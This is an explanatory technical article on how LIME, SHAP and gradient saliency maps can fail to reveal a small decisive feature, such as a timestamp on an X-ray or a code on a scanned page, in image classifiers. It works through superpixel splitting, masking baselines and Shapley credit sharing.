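# LIME, SHAP and saliency maps on image classifiers: when each fails to show a small decisive feature

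## What do LIME, SHAP and saliency maps try to show, and what is a small decisive feature?

LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency maps are methods for finding which parts of an image led a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to its answer. People mostly use them to check what the classifier relies on. A program that detects cancer, for instance, might rely on the tumour or on another feature of the image that happens to appear with cancer. The check is hardest when that other feature is very small.

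Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe such a case as a thought experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A neural network learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images show cancer far more often, and each has a small timestamp in the top-left corner. Because the timestamp predicts the diagnosis, the network may come to rely on it. It would then do well on new images from the same two places but badly at a hospital that prints no timestamps, or prints them on everything.

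Anyone who already suspects the timestamp can test it by running the network on the same X-ray with and without it and comparing the outputs. But nobody can list in advance every oddity in a large collection of images, so people use a method that marks the important regions and look through the marked images for anything that should not be there. This only works if the method marks the timestamp.

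An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a number, usually a probability, for each possible category, or class. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a photograph for which Google's Inception network returned 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The output doesn't include reasons for these numbers. A post hoc explanation is an account of such an output, produced afterwards from the trained model without changing it.

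For images, an explanation is usually an attribution map, which gives every pixel or region a score meant to express how much it contributed to the output for one chosen class. Software often shows these scores as colours over the image. Ribeiro and colleagues instead kept the ten highest-scoring patches for each class and greyed out the rest of the photograph. Their map for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which made it easy to understand why the network confused acoustic and electric guitars.

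### What each method measures

LIME, SHAP and gradients each use a different quantity to measure how much a feature contributed to the answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on the purpose of saliency maps. A user may want to know why the answer was "husky", or why it was "husky" and not "Shih-tzu", and one map may not explain both.

LIME and SHAP both depend on masking, or replacing part of an image with a neutral value and running the model again to see how the output changes. The neutral value, or a whole neutral image, is called the baseline and represents the absence of a feature. A baseline is needed because most classifiers can't accept an image with missing pixels. It can be grey, black, a blur or the average of the surrounding pixels.

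LIME divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour that it treats as single units. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a different random selection of patches in each, and records the classifier's output on each copy. It then fits a much simpler model, which predicts the output as a weighted sum over the patches left visible. Each patch's score is its weight in that sum. LIME's map therefore shows which patches matter in a simple approximation of the classifier that only needs to be accurate for variations of this image.

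*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP starts from a base value, which is the output expected when nothing about the image is known, and adds the image's regions one at a time until the image is complete. How much a region changes the output depends on which regions are already present, so SHAP averages the change over every possible order of adding them. This average is the region's score, known in game theory as its Shapley value. The scores add up to the difference between the base value and the actual output.

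A basic gradient saliency map gives each pixel a value for how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in that pixel, without masking any of the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The method is very fast because one backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, applies the same idea to a late layer of the network and stretches the resulting coarse map over the image.

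A region can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, masking the timestamp might overturn the diagnosis, while brightening it slightly might do nothing, because the network's response to a clearly printed timestamp may already be at its maximum. Zhou and colleagues point out that each method describes some mathematical property of the model, and that treating that property as "importance" needs separate justification.

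The baseline matters too. Masking with black does not remove a black mark on a grey background. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, advises always reading scores from SHAP and similar methods relative to the baseline, because a different reference image can give a very different map. The choice of baseline also affects tests of the maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) masked the high-scoring regions of breast MRI scans to measure how far the classifier's confidence fell, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value.

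### "Small" and "decisive" are separate properties

Here, a feature is small if it covers a few per cent of the image or less. In the mammograms Jaheen (2026) examined in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, the median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast, and an even smaller share of the full image, which includes the dark background. Size also depends on the resolution of the image the model receives, which is often a shrunken copy. A stamp 100 pixels wide on a scan 2,000 pixels wide is only about 11 pixels wide after the scan is reduced to a width of 224 pixels, a common input size.

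A feature is decisive if removing or changing it substantially alters the model's output. Whether it is decisive depends on the model as well as the image. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. Both were accurate on horses. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures carry a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, and the tag is distinctive to horse pictures. One classifier, an older type built on Fisher vectors, relied on the tag in the lower left corner. Cutting the tag out weakened its "horse" decision considerably, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its output from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep neural network, gave virtually the same output with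 or without the tag.

Large features can also be decisive. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. A feature like this is much easier to show on a map than a small one because it takes up a good part of the frame.

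Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built cues of different sizes into the same task. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and indicated the class with a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. Then they tested the networks on images where the cue no longer matched the class. Accuracy fell most for the corner square and the overall tint, the smallest and largest cues, so size was evidently a poor predictor of how heavily a network relied on a cue.

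Under this definition, a network can use a feature that is not decisive. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell which of three hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from one of them. Part of the strong evidence it used was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Yet when the researchers divided the images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would presumably have changed very little, even though the network used it. Zhou and colleagues explain that when either of two clues is enough, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so a removal test wrongly classes that clue as useless.

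To separate the question of size from such complications, suppose that a 224 by 224 pixel image contains a 12 by 12 pixel mark that alone decides the class. The classifier returns "positive" if the mark is present and "negative" if it is not. The mark occupies 144 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.29% of the image. This is a simplified version of the timestamp case, and a correct map would put its whole score on those 144 pixels. A map that spread its score evenly, or at random, would put about 0.29% of the total there.

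In an image without the mark, the evidence for "negative" is the empty square where the mark would have been. Zhou and colleagues allow for this in their tests by counting a score as correct if it falls anywhere a mark could have appeared.

### How a map can fail to show the mark

Three questions about an attribution map are easy to confuse: whether the model used the feature, whether the map gives it a high score, and whether a person looking at the displayed map would see it. In the example of the 12 by 12 mark, the model uses the mark by construction, so any failure must be in the map or its display. The map can fail to highlight the mark, blur it, or hide it among other highlighted regions.

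A map fails if it scores the decisive pixels no higher than parts of the image that the model ignores. This can happen because of how LIME forms its patches, how SHAP groups and samples regions, or, in saliency maps, how gradients behave around strong evidence. This is the most dangerous outcome for the user because nothing looks wrong. The doctor in the timestamp case sees some colour over the lungs and none in the corner, and concludes that the network ignores the corner.

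A map blurs the mark when it gives a high score to both the mark and a much larger region around it. Coarse maps inevitably do this. The maps that Zech and colleagues made had 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels. The 12 by 12 mark would fill 14% of one cell. A finer grid reduces the problem only partly. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 cells of 16 by 16 pixels each. They located the part of the picture that distinguished one hand sign from another, but could not separate the individual fingers. The mark would fill 56% of a cell that size if it fell entirely inside one. LIME can also blur the mark when the mark shares a superpixel with some of the background, because the whole superpixel is then highlighted.

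A blurred map is still useful because it shows the user which corner of the X-ray to check. A user who suspects the timestamp can then cover it and run the network again. But the map can't show whether the evidence in that corner was the timestamp, the edge of the film or the patient's shoulder.

Even when the scores are right, the picture made from them can hide the mark. Zech and colleagues found that so many regions of the X-ray counted in favour of the correct hospital that the metal token did not stand out until they subtracted the average score from the map. Displays that show only the top few regions carry a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues note that a short list may leave out something important, while a long one brings in irrelevant regions that obscure what the model actually relied on. The mark can also be hard to see because it is so small. On an image printed five centimetres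 wide, the 12 by 12 mark is less than three millimetres across and sits under a layer of colour.

People also overlook things that are in plain view. Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network, which ignored the source tag, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, the strips that software adds at the borders to make an image square. On aeroplane pictures these strips were mostly plain blue. The researchers had inspected the maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this, and found it only with an automated procedure that groups similar maps. The strips run along the image borders and are not especially small, so a 12 by 12 mark would probably be easier to miss under the same inspection.

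The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If the mark is in the map but hard to see in the picture, a better display can make it visible. If the mark is blurred in the map, a finer grid or smaller patches may sharpen it. If the map doesn't capture the mark at all, changing the display can't reveal it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and ground truth

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that many researchers had confused. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They wrote about models that process language, but the distinction also applies to images. Poolpol and colleagues describe a faithful map as one that picks out every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

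If the network relies on the timestamp, a map that highlights the tumour is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight a corner that looks empty, and many people would take that for a malfunction. Users most need to find marks such as the timestamp, which should not influence a diagnosis, but a map that shows them will tend to look wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with its help, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct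 answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

Dembinsky and colleagues offer evidence that a real network's maps can come to look much more sensible without a matching improvement in the network itself. Some of their training procedures rewarded a network for producing maps that agreed with the outline of the clothing. These procedures raised the share of the map's score that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points.

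Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. That seems right, but an overall score can hide a failure to show a small decisive feature. A map that gives zero to every pixel of the 224 by 224 image is correct for 99.7% of them but misses the entire decisive feature.

Measuring faithfulness requires ground truth, meaning the region that the model is known to rely on, and nobody has this for ordinary photographs. Molnar's chapter illustrates the problem with a picture of a dog behind a book, which a network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The basic gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. The Grad-CAM map looks absurd, but we can't tell from the maps alone whether the method failed or the network responded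 to the book. A radiologist's outline of a lesion doesn't provide the ground truth either, because it records where the disease is. As Jaheen points out, a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something elsewhere.

To know which feature a network relies on, experimenters usually add a mark to the images and arrange the training so that the network cannot reach high accuracy without it. Zhou and colleagues assigned the labels at random and then added the mark to the images of one class only, so the original content of the images did not help predict the label. Any network that classified nearly all the images correctly must have used the mark, and a faithful map of that network has to show it.

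## When does LIME hide a small feature?

LIME scores patches of an image rather than single pixels. So whether a planted mark shows up on its map depends heavily on where the patch borders fall and on what LIME puts in place of a hidden patch.

### The algorithm and its default settings

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard image implementation of LIME. LIME first divides the image into patches called superpixels, using the quickshift algorithm, which groups pixels that are close in both position and colour. On photographs 299 pixels wide, quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per image, averaging roughly 1,500 pixels each.

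LIME then makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, every patch independently has a 50% chance of being hidden. By default LIME fills a hidden patch with that patch's average colour, though the user can choose a fixed colour such as black. The classifier runs once on each copy, so the query budget (the number of runs per image) is 1,000.

LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A copy with a share t of its patches hidden has a weight of exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), where the bandwidth ν is 0.25. The untouched image would have a weight of 1, and a copy with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 0.5. In practice, the method is less local than its name (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) suggests. If each of 72 patches is hidden on a coin toss, about 95% of copies have between 28 and 44 patches hidden, and the weight only falls from 0.68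 to 0.32 over that range. LIME almost never runs the classifier on an image with just one patch missing, so its scores describe a patch's average effect in an image that is about half hidden.

Finally, LIME fits the coefficients in its weighted sum of the visible patches by ridge regression, which slightly penalizes large coefficients. With 1,000 copies and 100 patches or fewer, the penalty hardly matters. The user usually sees the five patches with the highest positive coefficients.

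### The score of a whole mark and of a split one

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, and derived those values. When the bandwidth is large, a patch's coefficient is the classifier's average output over the copies that show the patch, minus its average output over the copies that hide it.

They applied the formula to a toy classifier that returns 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A detector for the 12 by 12 pixel mark of the previous section could work the same way. Suppose for now that LIME paints hidden patches black. If the whole mark lies inside one patch, the output is 1 whenever that patch is visible and 0 whenever it is hidden. That patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. These coefficients are the same whether the mark fills the patch or takes up a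 hundredth of it.

LIME gives a mark smaller coefficients if a patch border cuts through it. The detector responds only when every piece of the mark is visible, so showing one piece matters only in copies that also show all the others. With p pieces, the others are all visible in one copy out of 2^(p−1), and each piece gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). That is 0.5 for two pieces, 0.25 for three and 0.0625 for five. The first cut halves the coefficient even if only a sliver of the mark crosses the border. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on handwritten digits with 1,000 copies and black replacement, and the coefficients were close to these predictions.

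LIME's patches can split even a small mark. If the patches were squares 29 pixels wide, about 60 would cover a 224 by 224 image, and a 12 by 12 mark placed at random would fit inside a single square only about 39% of the time. Real superpixels follow colour edges, so they should split a mark less often if it contrasts well with its surroundings, but this doesn't help when the mark is faint.

A low coefficient is also harder to tell from chance. When the mark is in five pieces, only about 31 of 1,000 copies show all of it. The classifier's output has a standard deviation of 0.174 across the copies, so the standard error of each coefficient is roughly 2 × 0.174 / √1,000, or 0.011. A true value of 0.0625 is well above that error. With 100 copies, which a user might choose to save time, only about three show the whole mark and the standard error rises to 0.035. In an image with 60 patches, 55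 don't matter, but the highest coefficient among them would typically reach about 0.08 by chance, above the true value for the five pieces. With 1,000 copies it would reach only about 0.025, and the five pieces would fill the display.

So in this toy case, the default number of copies is enough for a mark split into five pieces. Each additional cut halves the number of copies that show the whole mark, so with eight pieces, about four copies in 1,000 would show all of it. A real classifier also reacts to other parts of the image, which adds noise.

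LIME gives each of five pieces a coefficient of only 0.0625 when the detector needs all of them. If each piece instead independently added a fifth of the output, each would get 0.2. But if any one piece were enough, each would again get 0.0625, because a piece would matter only when the other four were hidden. When there are just two clues and either is enough, LIME has an advantage over covering one clue at a time. Covering either one alone changes nothing, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out, but LIME hides the other clue in half its copies and so gives each a coefficient of 0.5.

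### When hiding a patch leaves the mark in place

LIME can give a patch a score only if hiding the patch changes the classifier's output. Garreau and Mardaoui show this most clearly for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. LIME's coefficient for a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of weight × (pixel value − replacement value). If the replacement values are close to the original ones, the coefficient is close to zero even if the weights are large.

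By default, LIME hides a patch by filling it with the patch's average colour, which changes nothing if the patch is all one colour. Suppose the 12 by 12 mark is a plain white square on a dark background, and quickshift makes the square a patch of its own. The average colour of that patch is white, so hiding it replaces white with white. The mark is then present in all 1,000 copies, the classifier returns "positive" every time, and every patch in the image gets a coefficient of zero.

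Now suppose that quickshift segments the image less accurately and puts the square in an 836-pixel patch whose other pixels are black. The patch's average colour is a dark grey, at 17% of full brightness. Hiding the patch removes the mark, and the patch gets a coefficient of 1, so the less accurate segmentation is better for the user in this example. LIME should detect printed text more easily than a plain square if the strokes and background share a patch, because averaging them makes the text illegible. If quickshift separates the strokes from the background, the text may stay legible. Filling hidden patches with a fixed colour avoids this problem but creates the same one for any mark of that colour.

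Real networks are far from linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well the linear formula predicts what LIME highlights in three large photograph classifiers. They approximated each network by a linear one, averaging the network's gradients between the original image and its replacement. On 1,000 photographs, they compared the approximation's top five patches with LIME's. The overlap, counted as shared patches divided by all patches on either list, was between 0.35 and 0.43, against 0.05 for a random choice. The linear formula therefore explains much of what LIME highlights in real networks but also leaves much unexplained.

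### Printed codes on scanned documents

The RVL-CDIP dataset provides a realistic test. It holds 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and budgets, from files that tobacco companies had to release in litigation. During the litigation, the parties stamped nearly every page with a short identification code. The codes don't describe the document type, but pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category.

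*The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024) reports that codes of particular styles kept appearing in particular places on the page. Across ten document classifiers, 25–50% of predictions on RVL-CDIP depended strongly on seemingly irrelevant features. Only two of the nine explanation methods tested gave relatively faithful results, and LIME was not one of them. *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification* (Larson, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) then found that leading models lost substantial accuracy when the codes were obscured.

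*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It reports codes on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. A classifier given only the codes chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. In the "handwritten" category, about 99.9% of codes begin with the digit 5.

When Larson and Leach painted over the codes in white, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. General-purpose models that had never been trained on RVL-CDIP mostly did slightly better without the codes, so the pages had not simply become harder to classify. The seven image networks lost 11.6 to 18.3 points of accuracy on the 3,553 test pages for which a review could not settle on one correct category, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages. A network evidently relies on the code most when the rest of the page gives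 little support for the label, and can do without it on a typical page.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) asked whether LIME would reveal this habit. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP and ran LIME on invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that the network often confused. They hid patches by painting them black and compared several ways of drawing the patches. Two were standard superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC. SLIC grows compact patches of similar colour from evenly spaced starting points. The other methods used text-recognition software to put a box around each piece of text, laid a plain grid over the page, or combined the two. With text boxes alone, LIME never hides the space between them.

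With text boxes only, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of the 60 pages tested. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the usual display of five patches would have shown nothing at the code, whose average rank was about 39 and worst was 71.

This result is striking, but two features of the study favour the text boxes. Telnoff and colleagues picked the 15 pages because the text boxes had ranked the code first, and they do not report how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. They also do not report erasing the code from those pages to check that the output changed. An average page depends so little on its code that, on a few of the 15, the code may have been the most useful piece of text without being decisive.

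They also measured the quality of the maps in general:

| Patches | Agreement between runs | Fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one patch | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
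| Text boxes, rest in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The first column of numbers shows how similarly LIME ranks the patches when it runs again with new coin tosses, where 1 means an identical ranking. R² is the share of the variation in the network's output that LIME's weighted sum reproduces. Insertion tracks the network's confidence as patches return to a fully masked page in order of importance, and should be high. Deletion tracks it as they disappear from the full page in the same order, and should be low. The figures here come from the paper's table, which differs from its running text on some deletion scores.

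Text boxes score best on insertion and deletion and rank near the top in the other two columns. But the insertion scores aren't quite comparable, because with text boxes only, a "fully masked" page keeps its white background and any lines or pictures outside the boxes, while with SLIC it is entirely black.

### Why did SLIC miss the codes?

Telnoff and colleagues attribute LIME's failure to what they call dilution. They argue that a code is so small that SLIC merges it with the surrounding background, which weakens the code's contribution.

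This doesn't fit Garreau and Mardaoui's results. LIME's coefficient is a total for the patch, not an average over its pixels. If a patch contains the whole code and some blank paper that the network ignores, hiding the patch still removes the whole code, so the coefficient should be as high as it would be for the code alone. Merging blurs the map, but it should not send the code down to rank 39. The exception would be if blackening the paper around the code raised the network's confidence, which could cancel out the loss of the code. The low rank would then result from two opposing effects, not from the code's small size alone.

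Splitting the feature across superpixels is a better candidate. Telnoff and colleagues write that superpixels break text into many irregular pieces, and in one of their two illustrated examples the code is spread over several SLIC patches. The poor fit of LIME's weighted sum is also consistent with splitting. If the network responds only when all p pieces of a mark are visible, the best possible weighted sum reproduces p/(2^p − 1) of the variation in the output, which is 100% for a whole mark, 27% for four pieces and 16% for five. SLIC's average of 22% is between the values for four and five pieces, though anything else that makes the network's response uneven would also lower it.

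But splitting can't be the full explanation. If nothing but the code mattered, irrelevant patches would outrank its pieces only by chance. Chance seems too weak to explain so low a rank, because an agreement of 0.792 between runs means that SLIC's ranking is mostly reproducible.

The black masks may be the reason. RVL-CDIP pages are mostly white paper with dark ink, so a black mask changes blank paper by the maximum amount and leaves the ink unchanged. In the linear formula, this gives large patches of empty paper a lot of influence even if the network's weights there are small. The masks also cover about half of each page in irregular black blotches, which makes it unlike any page in the training data. If the network no longer recognises such a page as an invoice, it makes no difference whether the code is visible. For example, if the network responds to the code in only a fifth of the copies,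 the code's coefficient falls to about a fifth of its proper value, before any splitting. With text boxes only, the paper stays white in every copy, and the page still looks like a document.

The table gives some support for this. When the rest of the page was made into one additional patch, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359. Part of that change may come from how the scores treat such a large patch, but merging or splitting of the text can't be responsible, because every text box stayed the same. *DocXplain* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the poor performance of masking methods on documents mainly to hiding patches without regard to page structure.

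The most plausible explanation is that splitting lowered the code's score, while black masks lowered it further and raised the scores of its competitors. Nobody has yet separated the two effects. Rerunning the 15 pages with white masks would do so, as would adjusting SLIC's borders to keep each code in one piece.

### Choosing better patches

Smaller patches can sharpen a blurred map, but they also cut the mark into more pieces and leave LIME with more coefficients to estimate from the same 1,000 copies. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee that the coefficients are close to their final values requires a number of copies that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches. That is a cautious upper limit, and LIME needs far fewer copies in practice, but Telnoff and colleagues also found less stable results with more patches. When they divided the space around the text boxes more finely,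 from a 4 × 4 grid to a 30 × 10 grid, agreement between runs fell from 0.843 to 0.615.

It seems better to fit the patches to the evidence. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested this on microscope images of blood cells in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise cells infected with malaria, then took 85 correctly classified images, each with a single visible sign of infection, which they marked by hand. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, the average overlap between LIME's top patch and the marked area was 0.52 with quickshift's default settings, 0.86 with the Felzenszwalb method, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, which produces small, even patches.

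Quickshift rose to 0.89 once Schallner and colleagues tuned its settings. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from the defaults rather than the algorithm, which fits a wider finding that segmentation can matter more than the formula behind the scores. The figures are probably too high, since the methods were tuned to maximise the same overlap that the figures report. They also measure agreement with a person's judgement, and the network might have relied on something else. SLIC did very well on compact blobs in a cell and badly on thin strokes of text, so a good result on one kind of image doesn't give much reason to trust a segmentation on another.

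For documents, *DocXplain* separates ink from paper before it draws patches. It joins nearby ink into words, lines or blocks, and divides the paper with a grid. It then measures how the output changes when it removes these elements. It doesn't need to recognise letters, so it can also handle handwriting. But to keep the number of patches manageable, it assigns ink areas below a certain size to the background, so a small enough mark would not get its own patch.

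Users can also draw patch boundaries themselves in LIMEcraft, a version of LIME built by Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021). The user outlines a region or uploads an outline, and the software divides the inside and the outside separately, so that no patch crosses the line. They developed it after finding that LIME's automatic patches did not suit medical images well. In one photograph of a skin lesion, LIME had split the lesion into two large patches and the surrounding skin into much smaller ones. In another, part of a lesion shared a patch with healthy skin. LIMEcraft lets the user choose how many patches to put inside the outline, but by Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, dividing the region more finely may again lower each patch's score.

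Twenty volunteers who tried both tools on five everyday photographs rated LIMEcraft higher on every question. The study asked for their opinions but didn't test whether they could find a hidden feature. The main difficulty, which Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge, is that people won't outline a lesion they don't notice. A user who already suspects the timestamp in the corner of an X-ray can just cover it and run the classifier again, which takes two runs instead of 1,000. Text boxes are a useful compromise because the software finds them even when the user suspects nothing, but they only capture evidence that is text.

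LIME can also hide a small feature when the segmentation puts the whole image in one patch. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria et al., 2021) reports that the default segmentation can do this on low-resolution images. The survey's test images included handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide. LIME then has no patches to rank, and the map highlights the whole image. This failure is easy to notice, and the user can correct it by adjusting the segmentation settings. It is harder to notice a problem when quickshift returns 60 reasonable-looking patches and one of their borders runs through the mark, because the display doesn't show the borders unless the user asks for them.

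## When does SHAP hide a small feature?

LIME scores a patch by its effect when about half the image is hidden. SHAP averages the effect over every stage between a fully hidden image and a complete one, so it is less affected when a patch border cuts through a small mark. Nobody can compute that average exactly for an ordinary photograph, so SHAP software estimates it. Most of the ways SHAP loses a small feature come from this estimation.

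### How Shapley values share out the credit

In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) write the Shapley value of region i as

φ_i = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here n is the number of regions, and f(S) is the classifier's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i. The difference at the end is the change in output when region i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before i.

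Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and a detector returns 1 if it finds a mark and 0 if it doesn't. The regions can be revealed one at a time in six orders. If only A contains a mark, the output always changes from 0 to 1 when A is revealed, so A gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. If A and B each contain a mark, the output changes when the first of them is revealed. Each comes first in three of the six orders, so A and B each get 1/2.

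When any one of k marks is enough to produce the classifier's output, SHAP gives each mark 1/k of the credit. A repeated feature can therefore look unimportant even if the classifier relies on nothing else. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system. If the output depended only on whether at least one of them was present, each would score about 0.03, and the metal token would score the same as the others.

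A and B also get 1/2 each if the detector needs both marks, because the output then rises from 0 to 1 only when the second mark appears. The map is therefore the same whether the detector needs both marks or only one. Covering A alone would distinguish the two cases, because the output would stay at 1 if either mark is enough and fall to 0 if the detector needs both.

The same arithmetic applies when borders cut a single mark into p pieces and the detector needs all of them. SHAP gives each piece 1/p, while LIME gives each about 1/2^(p−1). For five pieces, that is 0.2 from SHAP and 0.0625 from LIME. The SHAP scores add up to 1 for any number of pieces.

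### Four algorithms under one name

The exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every combination of visible regions, and 60 regions have more than a billion billion combinations. SHAP covers several algorithms that avoid evaluating every combination, and they miss small features for different reasons.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with the general method, is the version of SHAP closest to LIME. On images it usually works with superpixels, and like LIME it fits a weighted sum to the outputs for randomly masked copies. But Lundberg and Lee weighted the copies so that the coefficients approach Shapley values as the number of copies grows. With 60 patches, about 22% of the total weight goes to copies with only one patch hidden or only one visible, which LIME almost never produces. These copies help with split marks. But Kernel SHAP can't locate a mark more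 precisely than the patches allow, and it fails in the same way as LIME if the colour that replaces a hidden patch leaves the mark in place.

GradientExplainer scores individual pixels instead of patches. It draws a random image from a background collection, picks a random point on the straight path between that image and the input, and computes the network's gradient there. It then multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the difference between the pixel's value in the input and its value in the background image. The pixel's score is the average of this product over many draws. SHAP's developers call this method expected gradients.

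This average can miss a mark if the network responds to it abruptly. Suppose the output is flat except for a jump within a stretch covering 2% of the path. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) used 20 random points. With that many, there is a 67% chance that none falls in the stretch, in which case the mark gets almost no score. With 200 points, the chance is 2%.

DeepExplainer compares the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on background images, and passes the difference in output back to the pixels layer by layer. The rule at each unit approximates a Shapley value for that unit. According to SHAP's documentation, the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output on the background images. The total is therefore fixed, but the approximations at each unit can still assign part of it to the wrong pixels.

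GradientExplainer and DeepExplainer score individual pixels, so they don't blur a mark across a patch. On large images, though, the coloured pixels can be too small to see. Some of the maps that Teneggi and colleagues made with these two algorithms looked empty for this reason.

The Partition Explainer is SHAP's default algorithm for images. It needs no gradients or superpixels. Its weaknesses are more closely related to the size of the feature than those of the other three algorithms are.

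### How the Partition Explainer closes in on a mark

The Partition Explainer cuts the image in half across its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and can continue down to single pixels. Suppose it has cut a rectangle T into halves T1 and T2, and Q is the part of the image outside T that is currently visible. Rashid and colleagues derive this formula for the score of a pixel i in T1:

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T2, T1) + ½ Ω_i(Q, T1)

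The pixel's score is the average of its score with the other half visible and its score with the other half hidden. The algorithm applies the formula again to T1, and so on. Once it stops dividing a rectangle, it measures how much revealing the whole rectangle changes the output, and shares that change equally among the rectangle's pixels.

The result is known as an Owen value. Unlike a Shapley value, it is based only on orders in which the members of a group appear one after another. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the correct name for a nested hierarchy of groups is the Winter value, but the SHAP literature uses "Owen value". The grouping can change the scores. Suppose an image has three marks and any one is enough for the classification. Each mark then has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them are in the left half and one is in the right, the Partition Explainer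 first gives 1/2 to each half, so the marks on the left get 1/4 each and the one on the right gets 1/2.

Each cut doubles both the number of rectangles and the number of contexts (combinations of visible surroundings) in which the algorithm must test each one. The number of runs therefore grows as 4^d, where d is the number of successive halvings. By Rashid and colleagues' recurrence, a complete expansion to depth d takes four times as many runs as one to depth d − 1, plus two.

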